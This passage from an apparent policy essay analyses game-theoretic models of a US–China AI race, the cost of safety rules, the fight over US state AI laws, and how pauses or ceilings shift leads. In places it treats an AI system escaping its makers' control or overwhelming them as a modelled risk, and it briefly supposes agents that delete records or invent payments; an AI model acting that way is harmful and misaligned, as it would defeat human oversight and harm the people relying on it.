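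Pr(*i* wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × lead))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 percent if *m* is 10, and 99 percent if *m* is 50. When *m* is low, giving up safety improves a state's chance of winning only slightly, so states give up little. As *m* rises, risk usually rises too.

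When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less hard, or that they are close together and cut safety drastically. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous only when *m* is above about 6, the value at which a lead of 0.1 wins roughly 65 percent of the time. Below that, it makes the race safer.

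Both secrecy and openness have done harm in past races. Secrecy did so in the missile gap, and openness did so with Sputnik. The launch showed the United States that it was a close second, and the American satellite programme, which had been slow and low in priority, put a satellite in orbit within four months. But South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a regional race, because its rivals did not know how far behind they were.

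Their example of decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident that a bomb was feasible. Spending soared, and the first test went ahead in 1945 although some of the physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The case fits their argument, but it has other explanations. Many of those physicists were not yet working on weapons in 1939, and by 1942 their countries were at war. Einstein later wrote that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known the Germans would fail.

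It is hard to say which side of the line AI falls on. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and that describes much of recent AI progress. If they are right, published test results could be making the race more dangerous, because they already show how close the United States and China are on released models. But secrecy about unreleased models would not help if it led each government to assume the worst.

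One version of the model drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser can cause one too, each state controls less of the total risk and gains less from being careful, because its rival may cause a disaster anyway. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, *W* is 1 and both states are equally responsible, each chooses half the safety it would if only the winner mattered, except where that level was already at its maximum.

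### When the laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that whether a wide gap is safer than a narrow one depends on hostility, whereas the rule *s* = Δ/*W* suggests that it always is. In the paper's model, states can delay using a technology while they learn how to reduce its risks. If hostility is moderate, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds off until it has caught up, so the risk rises as the gap closes. If the two are bitter rivals and the laggard is fairly close, it gambles on a technology it doesn't yet understand, and in that case closing the gap makes everyone safer.

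The difference comes from whether states can wait. In the earlier model each team chooses once, so the laggard can hope to win only by taking more risk than the leader. When states can wait, one that has drawn level has a reasonable chance of winning later with a safer system, but a laggard running out of time may not have that chance. A government that wants a longer lead so that it can take more safety measures should therefore also ask how its rival would respond to being left behind. That response could be worst under the same hostile conditions that made the lead seem necessary.

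Stafford and colleagues also warn that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a state could deploy a powerful system with a 20 percent chance of disaster or a weaker one with a 5 percent chance, and it chooses the weaker. If researchers then cut the powerful system's risk to 10 percent, the state may switch to it, which doubles the risk it actually takes from 5 to 10 percent. This can happen only if competitors were avoiding the riskiest systems before the research made them safer. If they were already using those systems, making them safer reduces the danger.

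### Four worlds for a pause

In all the models so far, states choose how much safety to accept, or which version to deploy and when. A pause is closer to a yes-or-no choice, and in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model it that way. Two states are trying to build superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. The researchers conclude that pausing can be in a state's own interest. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe, but anyone can check the mathematics in the appendix.

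A state gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − *W* for losing safely, and −*C* if humans lose control of the winner's system. The main change from the older models is that *C* can be above 0. Their payoffs correspond to a *C* of 0, so a catastrophe is never worse than total defeat. At *W* = 1, a *C* of 2 makes the drop from defeat to catastrophe twice as large as the drop from victory to defeat.

A racing state has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins, its system has a 15 percent chance of escaping control. A pausing state has a safety level of 1. The frontrunner leads by Δ, and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both states race or both pause, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). This is the same curve as before, with *m* equal to 1/σ. Racing against a state that has paused has the same effect as adding 0.15 to the racing state's lead.

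Take two equal states with σ = 0.1 and *W* = 1. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning safely. If one of them breaks the pause, its chance of winning rises to 81.8 percent. These are the expected payoffs for a state, rounded:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.500 | 0.182 − 0.123*C* |
| **State races** | 0.695 − 0.123*C* | 0.425 − 0.150*C* |

If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause too once *C* reaches about 1.59. Racing would raise its chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points, but it would also raise the chance of catastrophe from zero to 12.3 percent. If its rival races, the state should pause only when *C* is above about 8.86. Pausing alone is unattractive mainly because it lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 percent to 12.3 percent, since the careless rival will probably win. It also lowers the state's chance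 of a safe win by 24 percentage points.

For other values, let *L* be the state's chance of losing when both do the same. With a safety level of 0.85 and σ = 0.1, the state joins a mutual pause when

*C* ≥ 5.18 × *W* × *L* − 1

and it pauses alone when

*C* ≥ 19.73 × *W* × *L* − 1

| Situation | Joins a mutual pause when *C* is at least | Pauses alone when *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, *W* = 1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
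| Equal states, *W* = 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Equal states, *W* = 0 | any value | any value |
| Frontrunner, Δ = 0.2, *W* = 1 | any value | 1.35 |
| Laggard, Δ = 0.2, *W* = 1 | 3.56 | 16.38 |
| Equal states, *W* = 1, σ raised to 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

Roussel and colleagues divide the possible results into four worlds. For equal states with *W* = 1, a *C* below 1.59 means they are in Preemption, where each races whatever the other does. Between 1.59 and 8.86 they are in Trust, where each pauses if it expects the other to and races otherwise. Above 8.86 they are in Safe Harmony, where both pause without needing any assurance.

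Subversion, the remaining world, arises only when one state is ahead of the other. At Δ = 0.2, the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time if both states raced or both paused, and 62 percent of the time if it paused while the laggard raced. It therefore pauses even if the laggard races once *C* passes 1.35. Racing while the frontrunner pauses raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 percent to 38 percent, so the laggard races until *C* reaches 3.56. Between those two values, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard exploits the pause by racing. Above 3.56, the states do not need to trust each other, because the frontrunner pauses in any case and the laggard prefers to pause too.

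The state that is behind is harder to persuade to accept safety measures, because it would give up its best chance of winning. American resistance to even a testing rule in May 2026 is hard to reconcile with this, unless officials thought the US lead was too small to be comfortable or the danger was slight.

The model makes restraint look easier than it is, because a "pause" in it is closer to an agreement to go slowly than to a halt. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, safely, and wins. When *W* is 1, the other still loses everything.

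### What the framing changes

Governments act on the values of *W* and *C* that they believe in. The relative-capability framing raises the perceived *W*, because it concentrates attention on the difference between coming first and coming second. The absolute-risk framing raises the perceived *C*. (Grieco's *k* does a related job.)

For equal states, the condition for joining a mutual pause becomes *C* ≥ 2.59*W* − 1. Imagine two officials who agree about how bad a catastrophe would be, and both put *C* at 1. The first puts *W* at 0.7 and would join, since the threshold for *C* is then 0.81, but the second puts *W* at 0.9 and would not, since the threshold is 1.33. Lowering *W* enough could persuade the second official to join without any further evidence that superintelligence is dangerous. Neither would pause alone, which at *C* = 1 requires *W* to be below about 0.2.

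An official who says that the rival's victory would itself be the catastrophe sets both numbers at once, *W* at 1 and *C* near 0, which is firmly in Preemption.

In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe exercises they ran at RAND, an American research organisation, on how the US government should respond to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Participants who thought that AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it recommended a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. This matches what the models predict about perceived *W*, but it can't show that the belief caused the advice, because people who favour aggressive policies may also be readier to believe in a large prize.

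Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived *C* has been rising. They cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023, the government AI safety institutes that followed, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. This is decent evidence of concern, but the model requires concern to grow faster than the perceived prize, and neither a declaration nor a poll measures whether it has. If *W* went from 0.7 to 1 over the same years, *C* would have to rise by 0.78 just to keep a government's answer the same.

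### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a pause is hopeless often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state gains by cheating even on a partner it can trust. Their opponents call it a trust dilemma, or Stag Hunt. In the numbers above, equal states with *W* = 1 are in a prisoner's dilemma when *C* is below 1.59 and in a trust dilemma when *C* is between 1.59 and 8.86.

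The same is true of a model whose title suggests otherwise. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, let two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay an expected cost *c*. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, where *x* is the chance left to the cautious country. It is in a prisoner's dilemma when

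(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.2. Accelerating alone is then worth 0.3 × 60, or 18. If *c* is 10, each country accelerates even when it is sure the other won't. If *c* is 25, neither wants to accelerate while the other holds back. But once one country has accelerated, *c* is already lost, so the other always does better to accelerate too. This model has no equivalent of Safe Harmony.

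Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence can only be a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions of those who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival, and argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have good reason to attack the data centres before the system was finished. A system that could overwhelm any army could also overwhelm its makers if they lost control of it, and it would have to improve so fast that they would have little time to develop controls. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would hold enough power to end democracy at home.

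The two sides make different assumptions about how a state fares if it races while its rival holds back. Compared with mutual restraint, that state does better in a prisoner's dilemma and worse in a trust dilemma. Abraham and colleagues leave *c* free and list a link between the size of the prize and the size of the cost as a possible extension. Katzke and Futerman base their whole argument on that link. They argue that anything that makes *W* large also makes *C* large. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) comes somewhat closer to their view, finding that adding cumulative existential risks to his models could create conditions for cooperation.

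The link is persuasive for loss of control, because it is hard to build a system that has power over its owner's enemies but not over its owner. It is weaker for the danger to democracy, which is serious for citizens but may matter less to the leader who decides whether to race, since that leader may expect to be one of the people in charge. The link also doesn't establish how likely these dangers are. A government that thinks its engineers will almost certainly keep control can accept the whole argument and still see the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

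*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, works out how likely a loss of control has to be. If neither side builds, nothing happens and both get 0. A side that builds alone either wins or, with probability *q*, loses control. If losing control is *d* times as bad as winning is good, breaking a mutual pause pays only when

1 − *q* > *q* × *d*, which means *q* < 1/(1 + *d*)

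With *d* at 9, any *q* above 10 percent makes the race a trust dilemma. According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who both head AI companies, have put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more, so by their own estimates an agreement should be possible in principle. One reader objected in the comments that for someone in power, winning could mean not dying of old age, which would make *d* much smaller.

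This condition does not include *W*, how bad it would be to lose the race. If the rival has really stopped, there is no race to lose, and only the attraction of winning can tempt a state to cheat. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause still ends with a winner, so *W* also affects the decision to cheat. A true halt therefore removes the fear of losing as a motive to cheat, while an agreement to go slowly does not. A state driven by that fear would keep a halt it believed in, but one drawn by the gains from winning might still cheat.

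Fear of losing affects a state's choice again when the state is unsure whether its rival has paused. In the post's model, if *q* is 20 percent, *d* is 9, and defeat is as bad as victory is good, a state should pause when it is at least 44 percent confident that its rival has paused. If defeat is three times as bad as victory is good, the threshold rises to 62 percent. The relative-capability framing may do much of its damage to a pause by raising the confidence states need in their rivals, rather than by making cheating attractive.

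How confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same depends heavily on the stakes. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a mutual race, and 2 for a state that races alone, whose victim gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two payoffs, but their text makes the intended order clear.) With those payoffs, 11 percent confidence is enough. Equal states in the model by Roussel and colleagues need more when *W* is 1: 79 percent at *C* = 2, 48 percent at *C* = 3, and 20 percent at *C* = 5. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the post quotes, thinks no such agreement would be stable because breaking out of it is too easy. He could be right even if the race is a trust dilemma, because his claim is about how much confidence states could ever have.

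### How far to trust the numbers

Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of losing control. They chose this figure with surveys in mind, including results in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers gave such disasters at least a 10 percent chance. In their model, the risk a state accepts also sets the speed it gains. Raising the risk from 15 to 30 percent makes a state readier to join a mutual pause, with the threshold down from 1.59 to 0.58, but much less ready to pause alone, with the threshold up from 8.86 to 21.27. At 5 percent, the thresholds are 2.93 for a mutual pause and 5.16 for pausing alone.

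Much of this comes from tying speed to risk. If the risk rises to 30 percent while the gain in speed stays the same, both thresholds fall, to 0.29 and 3.06. If the risk drops to 5 percent, they rise to 6.77 and 32.08. A government that thinks racing is fast and fairly safe is therefore very hard to bring into a pause. Under all of these changes, joining still takes much less fear than going first, though the exact figures vary.

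States also choose more than once. Abraham and colleagues let two countries choose a pace and hold to it through a series of rounds, and AGI might arrive in any of them. In the example above with *c* at 10, accelerating alone was worth 8 more than restraint. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as it brings in at least 0.9 more per round in ordinary returns from AI than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, it must bring in 8 more. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI seems nearer. Restraint may not bring in more at all, since the country that accelerates may also win the customers.

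When countries respond to each other's past behaviour, the threat of permanent racing after any violation may keep each of them cautious. This requires that the others would notice a violation, that the contest is not too close to its end, and that until then each country does better under mutual caution than under mutual acceleration.

Modeling the decision as a choice between racing and pausing also leaves out most real safety policy. Roussel and colleagues expect that a middle option, building with more care, would be rational in a narrow range of cases. The older models, in which safety varies continuously, are a better guide to testing rules and the alignment tax, and their predictions are more pessimistic. In these models, even a state that would never abandon safety altogether reduces it a little when its rival is close, and the rival then does the same.

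Two governments may also assign different values to *C*. Suppose two equal states both have *W* at 1, but one puts *C* at 3 and the other puts it at 1. The less worried state races whatever the other does. The more worried state would have joined a pause, but 3 is far below 8.86, so it races too. In this case, convincing only one government of the danger does not change the outcome. Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, but outsiders can hardly derive a value of *C* from that.

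Finally, these models treat each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues concede that an American administration also wants to win the next election, which rewards short-term decisions, and Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies. But AI companies also compete in their own right, and the number of competitors affects the risk. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with *W* and µ at 1 and no team aware of any team's capability, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 percent to 80 percent. To reduce the number of teams, they mainly suggest encouraging teams to merge. A government could do that with its own companies, or ease their rivalry in some other way, without a foreign power's cooperation.

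## Measures that cost speed: the alignment tax and domestic safety rules

In formal race models, the modeller chooses how much a given amount of safety slows development. Legislators have no such figure, and much of the argument over domestic AI rules is about what it might be. The usual objection to a rule is that it delays the release of a model, which shortens the country's lead and thereby makes the country less secure.

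A safety rule delays a company only if it requires work that the company wouldn't have done anyway and can't do in parallel with other work. Large developers already test their models before release, so a legal duty to test may add less time than it seems to.

The delay shortens the lead only if the rival keeps its old pace, which it may not do. The rival's own government may also be slowing it down, or the rival may depend on the leader's releases. In distillation, for example, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, so it can't start until it has access to that model.

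The shorter lead harms security only if the government had a use for the lost weeks whose benefit outweighs the harm the test would have prevented.

Suppose a law requires a company to test a new model for 90 days before release. The company would have tested it for 40 days anyway, so the law adds 50. A rival was planning to distil the model, so the later release delays the rival by 20 days. The company's lead then shrinks by 30 days, a third of the figure that opponents of the law would probably quote. It would shrink by the full 90 days if the company had planned no tests and the later release did not delay the rival.

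The law professor Gilad Abiri attacks this objection most fully in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He calls the doctrine behind it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month gained does more for national security than removing any risk through oversight would. He argues that this belief assumes that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow development enough to matter in the race, and that reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away. He rejects all three assumptions, but his evidence is much stronger against some than against others.

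### How long a lead lasts

Abiri's best-known statistic is that the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. It comes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one there shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Over roughly the same period, the gap on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. At the time, the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and far more private investment.

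His explanation is that AI knowledge leaks through many channels. Developers published the weights of about two thirds of the foundation models (large general-purpose ones) released in 2023. Researchers take their know-how to new employers. In 2023 an intruder stole internal details from OpenAI. Imitation also keeps getting cheaper. The price of running a model at a fixed level of quality fell 280-fold in about two years.

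The thirteen-month figure is accurate, but the gap didn't keep closing. Abiri took his numbers from Stanford's annual AI Index, and a chapter of the next edition, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), shows a slightly wider lead after fluctuating over the year. China Daily relays estimates of the gap by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that fell steeply during 2026. The Chinese business site Huxiu reported the opposite trend in December in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), using Artificial Analysis's index.

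| Measure of the American lead | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on Chatbot Arena (Abiri; Stanford HAI) | 9.3% (January 2024), 1.7% (February 2025) | 2.7% (March 2026) |
| Bloomberg Intelligence (China Daily) | 15% (early 2026), 9% (May 2026) | about 3% (after a DeepSeek release in September 2026) |
| Artificial Analysis index (Huxiu) | 4 points (January 2026) | 18 points (8 December 2026) |

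The Arena percentages are the least informative. Arena ratings use the Elo system from chess, whose zero point is arbitrary, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage gap without changing how often voters prefer one model to another. With the top American model at 1,503 points, a 2.7 percent lead is about 41 points, which under the standard Elo formula means voters would prefer its answers about 56 percent of the time. Stanford HAI also warns that a high ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

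Some of the widening that Huxiu reports comes from the October rebuild of the index. But the gap on the new version then grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, because the best American model gained seven points and the best Chinese model gained one. The choice of test also matters when the gap is measured in time. DeepSeek's own published results put its V4 Pro about two months behind American models, while CAISI's estimate is eight months.

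Even with the tests fixed, the measured lag depends on how it is defined. The pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that scores rise in jumps as models are released, so a lagging model rarely matches an older leading model exactly. Measuring from the first leading model that scored higher makes the lag look too short, and measuring from the last one that scored lower makes it look too long. Raschka's figure of 93 days uses the first method, so it is more likely to be too low than too high.

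Abiri's evidence is also about the advantage of a single model, which is different from a country's lead. Rivals match any given American model within months. But Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have never been less than four months behind in that time. American companies have kept the lead by releasing something better before rivals catch up. Abiri is right that nobody has turned a burst of speed into an unassailable lead, but a lead of several months has lasted for about three years.

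Computing power probably explains more of that lead than light regulation does. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A testing rule would leave that advantage in place, but the advantage isn't permanent. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, notes that dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models, and that the food-delivery company Meituan trained one of them entirely on Chinese chips.

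### Whether a few months matter

The best reply to Abiri is that the lead is significant even though it is only a matter of months. Abiri himself grants that if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, "the sacrifice might prove rational". This reply has become stronger since he wrote, because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. By Huxiu's account, Anthropic's model Claude leads 26 percent of the company's research and development, up from less than 1 percent. At OpenAI, AI agents do 5.7 days' work per researcher each working day, up from half a day's work.

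Suppose a laboratory makes one unit of progress a month and its rival follows the same path three months behind, so the gap is three units. If AI assistance then quadruples the leader's pace, and later the rival's, a three-month lead grows to 12 units. A leader that stopped work for three months would give up four times as much progress as before. If some military or scientific ability appears only beyond a certain level, a 12-unit gap also makes it more likely that the leader has reached that level and the rival has not.

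Anyone who says that a few months can't matter in AI has to answer the compounding argument, but it doesn't justify opposing every rule that takes a few months. It is a strong objection to limits on training or on a company's internal use of a model, but a weak objection to delaying release for testing, because the laboratory keeps working on its next model in the meantime.

The compounding argument also assumes that research can speed up without hitting another limit, such as chip supply. And if progress does speed up that much, a flaw in one model can affect several successors before anyone notices. An official who believes in the acceleration should therefore want more testing inside laboratories, even while fearing the delay it causes.

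The value of a lead also depends on what decides the contest. According to analysts at JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the most capable systems will bring an unassailable strategic advantage, while China is betting that adoption and integration into physical systems will matter more. If China is right, a delay at the frontier would do less harm to a country's position than American officials think.

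Abiri argues against the security benefit by describing harms over three time horizons. He expects weak oversight to help hostile states with cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, spread the means of making biological weapons in the medium term, and push states into deploying systems they can't control in the long term. These are warnings more than a measurement of net benefit. They also mostly concern absolute risk, which may not persuade an official who thinks about relative position. A pandemic would hurt both countries, so in Grieco's formula it makes an agreement more valuable without changing the gap. But if disinformation does more damage in a country with open elections than in one with a censored press, lax rules also weaken the United States' relative position.

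### What safety costs in money and in time

People use "alignment tax" for several burdens that have little in common, and in a race delay matters most. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model and 0.5 percent of that, or $5 million, testing it before release. If the company expected the model to bring in $500 million a month, a 90-day delay would cost it up to $1.5 billion, or 300 times as much as the tests. The loss would be smaller if customers kept paying for the older model. A government that wants both safety and the lead should spend freely on making testing faster.

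Drug regulation shows that more funding can speed up safety reviews. A 1992 US law introduced fees on drug companies to pay for more reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration. The median review took 26.6 months before the law and about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. Abiri offers this as evidence that good procedures needn't slow an industry down. The figures show that one review system can be much faster than another. But 9.9 months is still longer than any current estimate of the American lead in AI, and a company opposed to testing would compare it with no review at all.

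Several of his other examples have the same weakness. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms try out new products under supervision. It cut the time to authorisation by 40 percent, but only relative to the regulator's ordinary process. Firms that completed the tests successfully attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they may have been better firms to begin with. He also cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main catalyst for growth. The survey was about digital assets, which usually means cryptocurrencies, so it is weak evidence about AI.

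The most relevant evidence comes from China, which has required security assessments of public generative AI services since 2023. The search company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators finished their assessment. Once the paperwork was standard, most leading Chinese models passed within weeks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Baidu's delay seems to have included time the regulator needed to learn the process, as well as time for the review itself. A country that fears delay therefore has a reason to set up its testing body early, before much depends on how quickly that body works.

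The Chinese rules also weaken a common American argument. In January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that Joe Biden had burdened American companies with his order on AI without asking whether China would do the same, and added, "Obviously not." China had by then been regulating its own AI companies for well over a year, though it was mainly concerned with political content and had dropped a plan for blanket licensing. In the expression *p* × *r* − *c*, China's own rules put *r* above zero without any treaty, so the United States loses less relative position by adopting a rule than it would against an unregulated rival.

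Abiri concedes that badly designed rules do harm. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs. Large companies can bear a fixed cost more easily than small ones. Gul counts three companies competing at the American frontier and dozens of Chinese firms with competitive models, so the same paperwork, if both countries imposed it, could well burden China's industry more.

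Lost performance is harder to measure than lost time, because it depends on which requests a model refuses and whether the user had a good reason for making them. In the best-known early measurement, from 2022, OpenAI used human feedback to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. The training lowered scores on some standard language tests, but OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing the original kind of training text back in. That result may not hold for today's agents, which have many more ways to cause harm and therefore more to refuse.

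### The attempt to bar state AI laws

American states have passed most of the country's AI rules, and the campaign to stop them has relied on the argument about speed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from regulating AI. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the AI race to China. Senator Ted Cruz, who planned similar legislation in the Senate, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

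Companies had made the connection two months earlier, in submissions to the White House that Abiri quotes. OpenAI said that state rules could hinder competitiveness and undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic also invoked China's progress, but its requests included a government able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

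The ban was far broader than concern about speed could justify. According to the Washington Post opinion piece *A Dangerous Plan to ‘Win’ the AI Race is Circulating*, it would have stopped states from enforcing existing laws as well as new ones. In 2024, 41 states enacted 107 pieces of AI-related legislation. Tennessee regulated AI replicas of artists, and Wisconsin required campaigns to label political advertisements made with AI. Neither law seems likely to delay a frontier model, so the national security objection, which assumes that regulation slows development, does not apply to laws like these.

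Supporters had a better argument about the number of laws. Following dozens of different rulebooks may slow a company down even if each one is reasonable, and the opinion piece accepts that companies find uniform laws easier. But this supports having one national standard, and the House bill would have removed the state rules without creating one.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a proposed ban on state AI regulation. Domestic rules bind only one side of the race, so concern about relative position should have been a stronger argument here than almost anywhere, yet it persuaded almost no senators to keep the ban. The vote doesn't mean that 99 senators rejected the race argument, because they were also considering states' rights and child protection, and a compromise on a shorter ban had just collapsed.

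President Trump then tried to pre-empt state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and told the Justice Department to challenge the state laws in court. An order can't repeal a state law by itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since the order.

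By June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years instead of the ten proposed earlier. In return, the leading American developers would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

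The proposed ban on state rules at first included no federal safety measure, but it had become an offer to replace many state rules with one federal rule. That could be a good trade for a government concerned about its lead, because regular audits of a few large companies might take less time than dozens of separate state requirements and examine the most dangerous systems more closely. Congress hadn't passed the proposal by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

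Politicians have also used China as a reason for more testing. In August 2026 the Democratic representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department that Chinese models might be only three to six months behind. He also complained that CAISI was no longer publishing its results on how those models spread Communist Party messaging. A politician who wants to win the race can easily support this kind of testing, because it examines the rival's models and takes no time from American developers.

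### Safety work that costs little or nothing

Some safety work makes a product better. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, human raters preferred the answers of a model trained on human feedback, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For users with the same preferences, the alignment tax was negative, because the smaller model followed instructions better and was far cheaper to run. A government focused on the race has no reason to resist such work and some reason to fund it.

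Record-keeping can have a similar effect. IBM reports that common standards for tracking where its training data came from cut the time needed to clear data for use by 58 percent for outside data and 62 percent for internal data. IBM sells AI governance software, so it has an interest in the result, but the mechanism is believable because staff don't have to trace a dataset's origin again for every project.

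Protecting a model's weights from theft is another case. It costs money and inconveniences researchers, but it keeps dangerous systems away from both criminals and the rival. Abiri lists theft among the reasons leads don't last, so a government that wants to keep its lead has a reason to require better security. Of the rules legislators might impose on developers, this should be among the easiest to defend to someone who cares only about winning.

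Reliability matters even more if the contest is over adoption, as China is betting. A hospital or bank will hesitate to give authority to an AI agent that sometimes deletes records or invents payments, and a developer that can prove its agent doesn't do this should win the contract. The developer could therefore gain customers sooner with an independent test than without one, even if the test delays release by a month.

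Safety work benefits a developer commercially only when it prevents failures that customers can see and will pay to avoid. A bank will notice if a model invents a payment, but not if the same model would help a stranger design a pathogen, and it gains almost nothing if the developer spends six weeks making sure the model won't. Companies under competitive pressure will therefore do plenty of work on reliability and too little on preventing such misuse. A government that judges safety rules by their effect on its lead over rivals will find rules requiring that prevention the easiest to drop.

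## Pauses and ceilings: who gains from a freeze

A testing rule can delay a model's release while the laboratory works on the next one. A pause stops that work too, so it has a much larger effect on which state is ahead. Who gains depends on the design. A state that pauses alone loses ground while its rival keeps working. If both states stop at their current levels, the leader keeps its lead. If they agree on a common ceiling, the leader has to wait there while the other state catches up.

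People tend to call all of these a "pause", which causes much of the public quarrel over pausing. An American official may warn that a pause would hand China the lead, while a Chinese commentator suspects that it would keep China behind. Both can be right, because the official means a unilateral pause and the commentator means a mutual freeze.

### A seven-month lead

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China, the gap that Finke assumes in his study of agreements to limit AI. Count progress in months of work at the normal pace, so that the United States starts at 7, China starts at 0, and each gains 1 a month. After a year they stand as follows:

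| | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No pause** | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| **The United States pauses alone** | 7 | 12 | −5 |
| **Both freeze** | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| **Common ceiling at 7** | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| **Common ceiling at 11** | 11 | 11 | 0 |

The unilateral pause turns a seven-month lead into a five-month deficit, and the freeze leaves the lead unchanged. Both ceilings eliminate the lead, the lower one in month 7 and the higher one in month 11.

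The estimate that a unilateral pause would leave China five months ahead is probably too pessimistic, because Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and would have less to copy once they caught up. If their pace then halved, China would end the year 2.5 months ahead.

Secret work during a freeze would undermine it. If China secretly continued at a quarter of the normal pace for a year, it would gain three months and cut the United States' lead from seven months to four. If the United States did the same, its lead would grow to ten months. The frontrunner has some protection, because even a rival that cheated at full speed would need seven months to catch up. If the United States discovered the cheating after three months and resumed work, it would still be four months ahead. If its lead were only 93 days, the newest estimate, China would have drawn level by then. The laggard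 has no such protection, since any cheating by the frontrunner puts it further behind.

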